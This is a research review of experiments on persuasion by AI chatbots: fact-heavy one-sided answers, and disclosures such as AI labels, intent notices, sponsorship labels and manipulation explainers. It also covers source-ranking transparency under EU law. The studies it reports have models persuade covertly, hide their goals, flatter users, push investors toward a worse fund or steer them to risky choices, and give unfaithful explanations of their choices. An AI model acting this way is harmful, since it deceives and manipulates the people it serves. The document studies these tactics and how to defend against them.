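Chatbots seem to persuade people largely by giving them facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change people's minds on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, worked less well.

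The strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The strength of this relationship is uncertain because only eight strategies were compared. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared models with expert human persuaders. The number of checkable claims accounted for much of the models' advantage and also predicted which people were more persuasive.

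An assistant could use the same method without saying anything false. Most political issues have plenty of facts supporting each side, and an answer could list twenty for a policy and none against it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points, so giving everyone the same one-sided list could be nearly as effective as tailoring it to each person.

However, the experiments don't show how persuasive true facts alone would be. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so false claims may account for some of the effect. The models also argued openly for one side and could answer objections during the conversation. A single 200-word message, which is more like a search answer, was less persuasive than a conversation but still moved opinions by about 7 points.

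None of these experiments completely separates selection from tone, argument and falsehood. Epstein and Robertson changed only the order of the pages, so their results show the effect of ranking, but the pages contained opinions and loaded language. Xu and colleagues come closest to isolating selection in AI answers. A cleaner test would give two groups equally long answers with the same number of true, plainly worded facts, and vary only how many facts supported each side.

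### What people learn from assistants

Assistants can also make people better informed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared chatbots with internet search in randomised trials published in 2025. People who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about as much as people who searched the internet. This is evidence against the fear that voters will generally be worse informed if chatbots replace search engines.

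Velez, Green and Sevi (2025) found that chatbots giving voting advice informed young voters without a firm party loyalty but seldom swayed them. This is compatible with the large shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because they instructed their models to persuade. Voters who learn where each party stands may also find that the party they already preferred is the best match.

Knowledge tests can miss omissions, though. They cover only the facts the researchers chose, so a user could answer every question correctly without learning about an important objection to a policy.

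*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) found that a well-informed chatbot could correct false beliefs. In the study, 1,265 people rated how strongly they believed political statements, some true and some false, on a five-point scale. They then saw responses from three other people, or from two people and a chatbot, and could change their ratings. Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average with the chatbot, compared with 0.10 without it.

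The chatbot also affected whose responses participants chose to follow. In later rounds, 70% of those who had seen the chatbot followed it at least once. Compared with the control group, they also tended to follow people with more accurate beliefs. However, the researchers had told the chatbot whether each statement was true and given it a database of news articles. An assistant answering a disputed question has no verified answer to work from. Proma and colleagues also warn that a malicious chatbot built the same way could spread false beliefs.

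Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chat interface improved learning immediately but not in the longer term. In a follow-up they also cite, people who used search and chat together answered complex questions about as accurately as people who used ordinary search, but were often confident even when they were wrong. If false confidence discourages people from checking an answer, they will also be less likely to discover what it left out.

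### Small shifts across many users

A small effect on each person can change a close election. Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn by multiplying the share of voters with internet access, the share of those voters who are undecided, and the effect of the rankings on them. With values of 80%, 10% and 25%, the result is 2%. The Australian election in their experiments had a margin of only 0.24%.

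This calculation assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased results and reacts equally strongly. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* objects to both assumptions, noting that some voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates. Voters also see advertisements, watch debates and talk to friends, so a biased search is one influence among many. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might fade quickly, but they expect repeated searches to strengthen it.

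In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained one month after the conversations. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with a similar bias can produce increasingly large shifts. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* extends the question to people who encounter the same bias on several platforms. A person who asks an assistant about politics every week might therefore be influenced more than any single experiment suggests, if the answers keep favouring the same side.

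Differences between assistants can offset some of this influence. Suppose 20% of voters ask an assistant about a two-candidate election, and biased answers move 3% of them from one candidate to the other, which is in the range Zweig calculated for India. If every assistant favours the same candidate, 0.6% of all voters switch candidates and the margin moves by 1.2 percentage points. If two-thirds of these voters use assistants that favour one candidate and the rest use assistants that favour the other, the margin moves by only 0.4 points.

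The five models asked about the 2026 Senate races had few sources in common, so their biases could cancel out. But in Japan, models from several companies steered left-leaning voters towards the same party, even with web search switched off. Biases from similar training could therefore add up across assistants even when the assistants cite different websites. And where biases do cancel out in the election result, individual voters have still made their choices using one-sided information.

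## Experiments on telling users about sources, sponsors and intent

A one-sided answer can sway people who don't realise it is one-sided, so one remedy is to tell them. Researchers have tested notices ranging from a plain "AI" label to a running commentary on a chatbot's tactics. Some had no measurable effect, and others removed at least half of the chatbot's influence.

### AI labels and hidden instructions

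Most people already know when they are talking to a chatbot, so a label telling them so changes little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared this kind of label with intent disclosure, which tells users what a system has been instructed to make them believe or do. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, about one of 60 policy issues. The model argued for an assigned position using the most persuasive instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which told it to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat.

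One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. EU law has required chatbots to give a notice of this kind since August 2. The remaining participants saw the same label and banner, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But 98–99% of every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one. The results rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

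The researchers estimated that disclosing the chatbot's instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose their instructions voluntarily.

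Even the participants who saw no notice knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chat, so the card did more than reveal that somebody wanted to persuade them. Much of its effect may have come from the order to hide the goal, which would make almost anyone suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the position, the method and the order together, so they can't separate the effects of the three. An honest account of an ordinary assistant's instructions, with no order to hide anything, might have a smaller effect.

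The remaining 6.3 points do not necessarily mean that the disclosure half failed, because someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side can still be persuaded by a true and relevant fact they learn from it.

AI labels may be more useful where people easily mistake AI text for something else. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with one-sided summaries on a search page, about 20% of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had included an AI summary. The label was in small print, and some people were probably concentrating on the content. A clearer label would have told these participants that the summary was written by AI, but not that it was one-sided.

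### General warnings

A short warning about AI in general can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Both models had instructions to change the participants' opinions, usually by arguing against them. Before the conversation, some participants read that AI models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information "in a biased or selective way".

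The warning reduced the average change in opinion by 48%. The researchers averaged percentages because the changes varied widely between topics. The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. If this accounts for some of the change, the warning removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

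In the Grok experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot had been instructed to take. This specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, not significantly more than the 3.2 points for the general warning. The chatbot probably revealed its side in its first reply anyway.

Of the notices researchers have tested on persuasive chatbots, this one comes closest to a warning about selection. Its effect resembles that of Enke's hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers, which also worked without revealing what was hidden. But the notice also mentioned manipulation, which may have alarmed people more than the mention of selective evidence did.

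A general warning appears above honest answers as well as slanted ones, so it might also make people discount good evidence. The experiments can't show whether it does, because none of the participants talked to a balanced chatbot. The warning doesn't seem to have put people off AI altogether, since participants' trust in generative AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant.

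Warnings about flattery have been less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and a second saw one saying only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

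The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot's morals less, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and see it as slightly less objective. But the warnings did not significantly change whether people thought they had been in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. The margins of error don't rule out a small effect, a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The disclosed instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had an effect of 0.25, though that experiment measured political opinions.

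Everyone in the flattery experiment used the flattering chatbot, so it can't show how much influence the warnings could have removed. Earlier studies, some by the same researchers, found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change.

People may also already allow for an AI's flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a sycophantic AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together. It concludes that people extract useful information from the advice and, on average, adjust for its sycophancy. If so, many people who are warned about flattery already suspect it.

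### Sponsored books

Sponsorship labels, a familiar form of disclosure, did little in the one large test with chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. Participants either searched on their own or talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

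| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

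The detection score is an average over all participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but even a 12-point reduction would be less than a third of the gap between 61.2% and chance.

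The detection score was only 35.1% even though the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't think of openly labelled promotion as bias. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many people saw the labels, but it is more informative for the chatbot that hid its purpose, where only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but participants still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as with the search engine.

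Participants had little reason to avoid a sponsored book. It was free, and it was no worse than the others on average because the researchers had chosen the sponsored titles at random. A label might matter more on an expensive product, or on one that the seller promotes because few people would otherwise buy it.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose between the book and the dollar again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels all along. They may have ignored the labels at first, or the full explanation may have bothered them more than the word "Sponsored" did.

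### A bank's undisclosed preference

When one option is clearly worse, researchers can measure how much harm biased advice does and whether disclosure prevents it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave investors a choice between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. The money an investor ended up with was proportional to

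$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)$$

where *x* is the amount invested each period, β is the fee for each purchase and α is the share of the fund that the provider takes at the end. One provider charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 40 units each period, the first fund gives 38 × 0.91, or about 34.6, and the second gives 34 × 0.97, or about 33.0. The first is better however the index performs. For anyone investing 67 units or more, the second is better.

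Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot running GPT-5 mini raised this to 87.2% when instructed to promote the better fund, and lowered it to 34.4% when instructed to promote the worse one. With neutral instructions, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time.

The researchers told another group of investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investors chose. Another participant played the bank and actually received the bonus. The disclosure made no significant difference to the investors' choices. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of this group chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who got the same advice from a neutral chatbot.

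Greubel and colleagues did not tell investors which fund earned the bonus. Investors could guess that it was the one the chatbot recommended, but the recommendation might equally have been honest. Milgrom's sceptical buyer, by contrast, knows exactly what the salesman wants to sell. The bank's name may also have offset some of the suspicion by making the chatbot seem more authoritative. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a vague statement that the adviser has a financial interest, but it did not test a specific one, such as "your bank earns more if you choose this fund".

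### Explaining manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a much more detailed form of disclosure. They cite earlier research in which disclosing a bias backfired, because people gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. They therefore designed their interface, DISARM, to explain the manipulation as well as announce it.

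In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a Gemini model for advice. The model had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or false urgency. Users could click to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and which hidden goal it served.

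Users' beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Users didn't need to confront the chatbot for this to happen. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and far more often disputed what it said or asked for something more specific. They offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages.

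This was a best case for DISARM, because it displayed the tactic and hidden goal that the chatbot had planned before each reply. A real tool would have to infer both from the conversation. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. Companies could disclose the tactics and goals themselves, but one that wanted to manipulate its users would be very unlikely to.

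DISARM also went beyond disclosure by describing the harm the hidden goal could cause and, in its summary of the conversation, explaining what a better assistant would have done. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from hearing a counterargument. As in the experiments with general warnings, no group talked to an honest chatbot, so Smith and colleagues can't say how often false alarms would lead people to reject good advice.

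A simpler warning can also work if it appears at the right moment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative design in AI conversations on about 150 people in five groups. One kind of warning, shown just as the manipulation occurred, made people comply less often, though they didn't report being more aware of manipulation afterwards. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, asking people whether they noticed a warning is a poor way to judge whether it helped them.

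### Lists of sources

Links to sources are the most common form of disclosure in AI search, and they raise trust even when they are wrong. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed nine of Google's AI answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans in spring 2024. The answers covered questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw only the text, and others also saw clickable references. In some of the answers with references, the researchers had replaced one good reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one.

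People trusted the answers with links more, and the bad references did not reduce this effect. This is not very surprising, because readers could discover the problem only by clicking the right link, but it suggests that people respond more to the presence of links than to their content. Links to three real trials that all favour a supplement would presumably reassure readers as much as links to a balanced set, though Li and Aral did not test this. Their trust score combined ratings of accuracy, completeness and bias, among other things, so it does not separately measure whether links made an answer seem more complete.

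Marking the low-confidence parts of an answer, by contrast, lowered trust, even when the well-supported parts were highlighted in green. A company that wants people to trust its assistant therefore has a reason to add links and leave out signs of doubt, regardless of which informs them better.

Small source labels without links seem to matter less. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong; one recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a numerical confidence score, by 0.16 standard deviations. On most measures, the labels did no better than no label. The differences disappeared once participants learned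 whether the answer was right.

Participants found it hard to judge the answers' accuracy. On a five-point scale, they rated correct answers 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. They saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested only the impression that source icons make. In interviews for the same project, one person said of links that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another said they would click a link, but probably not when in a hurry.

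In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more relied less on the underlying evidence, with a correlation of −0.29. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If links make people trust an answer more, some people may be less inclined to open them. In Li and Aral's study, however, participants who had links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those without.

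*Grounded and Transparent Response Generation for Conversational Information-Seeking Systems* (2024) reports that users found it easier to detect bias and a lack of viewpoint diversity than factual errors or invalid sources. It concludes that listing sources is not enough, and that a system should also state the limitations of its answer. Whether users notice a missing viewpoint probably depends on the subject, though. Most people know that gun control has opponents, but few would know if an answer about a supplement had left out seven trials.

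### Why the results differ

The notices that worked best gave people new information about what the chatbot was trying to do. The labels in the book experiment also gave people new information, down to the individual title, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. What people could do with the information probably mattered too. Someone who learns that a chatbot is pushing a policy can keep their previous opinion. Someone choosing between funds with confusing fees has no previous opinion to keep, and may feel that suspect advice is better than a guess. People who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar illness are in a similar position to the investor.

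Higher stakes might make people take a disclosure more seriously, but the evidence is weak. Disclosing the bank's interest didn't change the investors' choices, even though their own payments depended on choosing the better fund. However, participants earned only £4.46 on average. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of AI users said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. So people want more information when the stakes are high, but they may not use it.

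The way researchers measure influence could also explain part of the pattern. Disclosure had its largest effects on ratings of political opinions and beliefs, and little or no effect on choices of books and funds. A person who has just read that a chatbot is manipulative may guess what the researchers expect and move a rating slider less. People have less reason to please researchers when they choose something they will receive. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the flattery warnings didn't change ratings either. But it is a reason to test intent disclosure on real decisions before relying on the larger figures.

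People can also be sceptical of AI and follow it anyway. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they gave user reviews more weight than AI summaries. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants' rankings indicated. A warning to be sceptical would have told them to do what they thought they were already doing. *First Impressions* suggests showing people afterwards which source had influenced them more.

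In all of these experiments, people were seeing a notice for the first time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of disclosing intent may fade as users get used to it, and the same is probably true of warnings and labels. Someone who sees the same banner above every answer for a year will probably stop reading it, as people do with cookie notices. Warnings about biased rankings partly worked in Epstein and Robertson's later experiments, but those experiments also don't show whether the effect lasts.

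### Telling users how sources are chosen or what is missing

Nearly all the strong results come from chatbots instructed to persuade. An assistant that selects one-sided sources without telling users may have no such instructions. Disclosing its intent would then be truthful but wouldn't help users, because the skew could come from blocked crawlers or a ranking rule. The relevant notices for this kind of skew are criteria disclosure (the main rules a system uses to choose and rank sources) and omission disclosure (what it found and left out).

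A literature search found no experiment in which researchers told an assistant's users its actual selection rules and measured the effect on their beliefs. The closest is another part of Li and Aral's study, in which 812 people first read an explanation based on Google's account of its AI answers. It said that the system backs up its answers with high-quality web results, and that it can misinterpret sources or show bias. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it made people who had never used generative AI trust the answers more. The text was too general to help anyone judge a particular answer, since it didn't say what counts as high quality or which kinds of source the system tends to miss.

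At least one small study has tested telling users what an answer leaves out. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one covering several aspects of the topic and the other only one. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with a note under each answer. The note under the narrower one said that the answer "focuses on just one aspect" and named what it might have missed.

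In 19 of 100 comparisons, the notes changed the worker's preference from the narrower answer to the broader one. Similar notes about whether an answer had traceable sources changed preferences in 23 cases, and notes that linked each statement to a source did so in 27. These differences are too small to rank the three methods, especially as the questions also differed. Some of the questions about coverage were matters of taste, such as which Marvel film is best, and the workers could often see which answer was broader without the notes. Some workers didn't want breadth, including one who objected to a broader answer because the question had asked only for meat dishes.

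The study is too small to settle much. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the comparisons. Participants also saw a good answer beside a poor one, whereas users of an assistant normally see a single answer. Łajewska and Balog measured which answer people trusted, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. A related experiment, *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), gave users notes on an answer's source, the system's confidence and limitations such as one-sidedness. Łajewska and Balog report that good explanations of this kind made answers seem more useful, but this doesn't show that the explanations corrected anyone's beliefs.

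A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give all participants the same true but one-sided answer about a treatment, tell some of them how many studies the assistant had found on each side, and ask everyone how likely the treatment is to work. In the ten-item example, those counts were enough for a careful reader to work out the right probability. The experiment could show whether ordinary readers use the counts. A further group, given a balanced answer along with the counts, could show whether the disclosure makes people too suspicious.

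Outside the laboratory, disclosing omissions would also depend on what the assistant knows. Łajewska and Balog could name the missing aspects because they had built the narrow answers themselves. An assistant can report the studies it retrieved but left out, but it may not know about studies it couldn't reach.

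## Whether ranking and source criteria can be stated and checked

Someone has to write down an assistant's selection criteria before researchers can test whether disclosing them helps users. An assistant chooses its sources using several pieces of software, some of which were trained on examples and contain no rules that an engineer could copy out. A company can still truthfully say a good deal about how its assistant selects sources, but companies don't usually make the statements that outsiders could check most easily.

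### Why "relevant and reliable" settles so little

Suppose a company announces that its assistant ranks pages by relevance and reliability, and that relevance counts for more. Suppose also that every page gets a mark between 0 and 1 for each, and that the assistant orders pages by

$$\text{score}=w\times\text{relevance}+(1-w)\times\text{reliability}$$

where *w* is the weight on relevance. A shop's page about a sleep supplement gets 0.95 for relevance and 0.40 for reliability. A report of a clinical trial gets 0.70 and 0.90. If *w* is 0.6, the trial comes first, by 0.78 to 0.73. If *w* is 0.9, the shop comes first, by about 0.90 to 0.72. The announcement is true in both cases, and a reader would need to know whether *w* is above or below two-thirds to predict which page wins.

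The announcement also doesn't define "reliability". A company could measure it by a site's record of correcting errors, the number of other sites that link to it, or the number of people who visit it. A popular supplement shop might do badly on the first measure but well on the other two.

Many real rankers have no fixed *w*. A model trained on millions of examples may give a page's date great weight for a question about an election and almost none for a question about the boiling point of water. Internal documents for Google's search software that leaked in 2024 listed more than 14,000 attributes the software could record, but not whether or how much each one affected the results. Users could not work out from such a list why one page ranked above another.

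Engineers can still measure how much each factor affects a ranker's results, even if they can't fully describe the ranker. They could rerun 10,000 old queries without the pages' dates and count how often the top five results change, then do the same without the links from reputable sites. If removing the dates changes 4% of the lists and removing the links changes 30%, the company can truthfully state that links matter more overall. An average can mislead, because dates might determine the results for nearly every election query and hardly any others. Separate figures for news, health and shopping would be more useful.

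Ranking is only one step in selecting sources, so even a perfect account of the ranker wouldn't explain which queries the assistant wrote or why it cited only some of the pages it read. The company that runs the assistant may also not know some of the ranking rules. For example, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's search uses outside search providers, whose rankings OpenAI doesn't control.

Asking the assistant why it chose a source doesn't solve the problem, because a language model can give a plausible reason that has little to do with what caused its choice. Researchers have shown this by giving models example questions in which the right answer is always option A. The models then pick A more often on new questions, even when it is wrong, and their explanations almost never mention the pattern. Claude's explanation of its refusals to the Oversight Board's testers was similarly unreliable. An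 explanation based on rerunning the request with details changed would be better evidence. For example, if the assistant stops citing a page when engineers hide the publisher's name, the name influenced its choice.

Stated criteria also go out of date. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025, and a company can retrain a ranker without telling anyone. A dated archive of every version would let people look up the rules in force on the day they got an answer. It would not record side effects that the company hadn't noticed, such as a new search index's poor coverage of Hindi.

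Companies' most common objection is that published criteria help people cheat. This is a serious concern for some details. If a company revealed that pages with at least five statistics rank higher, thousands of sellers would add statistics. But secrecy has not prevented manipulation. ChatGPT cited the network of sites promoting Sean McCann even though whoever built it had no official list of ChatGPT's ranking factors.

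Companies could disclose some facts about selection with little or no help to people trying to manipulate it. A company could name the sites it excludes, the publishers it pays, the advertisers that pay it, the search indexes it uses and any sources it prefers by default. An excluded propagandist might respond by registering a new address, but would probably notice the exclusion without an announcement. A newspaper can't become a paid partner just by learning that another newspaper is one. These disclosures would not explain most individual answers, but each would be either true or false, unlike a promise to favour authoritative sources.

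### What companies publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. This makes it much harder to hide a crude instruction, like the one that told Grok to ignore certain sources. But the prompts Anthropic published in 2025 omitted the separate instructions for tools such as web search, which are the ones most likely to affect the choice of sources.

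Companies also publish specifications of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids ChatGPT to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counts concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints as steering. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis. Under both documents, then, a true answer can still mislead. A model can fall short of its specification without anyone deliberately breaking a rule. The specifications are most useful as standards that outsiders can hold the companies to.

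Google gives the fullest public account of ranking, mainly for its ordinary results. It lists five main factors, which are the meaning of the query, the page's relevance, quality and ease of use, and context such as the searcher's location. It says the weights vary with the query, so freshness counts for more in news than in dictionary definitions. It also publishes its long manual for the people who rate its results, with detailed examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy pages. Google says these ratings don't directly change a page's rank but help it decide which software changes to keep. None of this explains why AI Overviews use mostly different sources from the ordinary results beneath them.

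OpenAI tells website owners much less. It has told them that ranking in ChatGPT's search depends on several factors meant to help people find reliable and relevant information, and that nobody can guarantee a top position. A supplement seller could infer that OpenAI doesn't sell guaranteed positions, but users still couldn't tell whether a medical journal ranks above a shop.

Third-party ratings show that people can rate sources by exact criteria. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine published criteria with fixed weights. A site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, for example, and 7.5 for disclosing its ownership and financing. A publisher can see where it lost points and dispute them. Applying the criteria still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as false. When NewsGuard's ratings appear beside a chatbot's answer, they describe the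 sites in the answer but don't explain why the assistant chose them.

### Article 5 of the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation

European law already requires search engines to state their ranking criteria. The EU adopted the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation in 2019 to protect businesses that depend on online platforms. Under Article 5, search engines must describe the main parameters that "individually or collectively are most significant in determining ranking" and their relative importance (EUR-Lex). The description must be easy for the public to find, in plain language and up to date.

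If a business can pay to influence its ranking, the search engine must explain how and with what effect. If it demotes or removes a site after a third party complains, it must let the site's owner see the complaint. Article 7 also requires a search engine to describe any way it treats its own goods and services, or those of companies it controls, differently from others.

To address the objection about cheating, the regulation also lets search engines withhold their algorithms and any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people deceive or harm consumers by manipulating results. But its introductory text states that a company's commercial interests should never justify refusing to disclose the main parameters, and that the description of those parameters should use "actual data" on how much they matter. Experiments like the ones with dates and links could supply such data.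 The Commission has issued guidelines on what to include, though EUbusiness reports that they are not legally binding.

Article 5 would still leave large gaps for an assistant's users. It protects businesses that sell to consumers, for example by helping a hotel understand its place in the results, and doesn't address whether a reader gets a fair account of a medical dispute. A general description is enough to comply, even if nobody could use it to explain a particular answer. The regulation defines ranking as the relevance given to search results "as presented, organised or communicated". It is unclear whether this covers pages that a model reads but leaves out of its answer, because the user never sees them as results.

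It is also unsettled whether Article 5 applies to ChatGPT. The regulation covers services that search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the same "any format" wording from the definition that the Commission applied to ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. The argument for treating ChatGPT as a search engine under that Act is therefore also a strong argument under the regulation, but the Commission's decision concerned only the Act.

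Article 5 may not last, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the whole P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. ACT, a trade association for app developers, supports the repeal in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), arguing that newer laws have largely overtaken the regulation's aims. This argument is weak for search criteria, because the newer law's closest equivalent applies only to online platforms. A joint paper on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, argues for keeping permanent protection for business users, especially small firms.

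Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful technology companies, takes its definition of a search engine from the P2B Regulation. If legislators repeal the regulation, they will have to amend the act too, and Göhsl thinks they should use the opportunity to adapt it to AI.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved away from full repeal. Its April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed keeping Articles 5 and 7 in force indefinitely, or until another law replaces them. Its June paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept that compromise and added a review every three years. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the Council agreed its negotiating position on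 October 21, but the European Parliament did not yet have one. Article 5 remains the law until the two agree on a text.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar disclosure rule for online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that spread their users' content to the public. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so Article 27 doesn't directly cover how it chooses sources. The other duties in the table apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large.

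| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | State the main parameters of recommender systems, and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the risks their service poses to society, at least once a year |
| 35 | The same | Take reasonable and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | The same | Pay for an independent audit, at least once a year |
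| 38 | The same | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | The same | Give data to regulators and approved researchers, and explain algorithms to regulators on request |

Article 38 of the DSA could limit how far an assistant tailors its sources to what it has stored about a user, but it would not prevent the assistant from giving everybody the same skewed answer. Its scope is also slightly unclear, because the article refers to very large search engines, while the DSA defines a recommender system as something an online platform uses.

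The duties for very large search engines therefore give regulators and researchers more information than they give users. OpenAI must examine how it selects information and may have to explain this to the Commission, but Articles 34 to 40 don't require it to publish a list of ranking criteria. Search Engine Journal puts the maximum fine for a breach at 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

### Which part of ChatGPT the designation covers

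ChatGPT became the third very large search engine on August 31, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports that the category previously contained only Google Search, with 364 million declared monthly users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing their counting methods.

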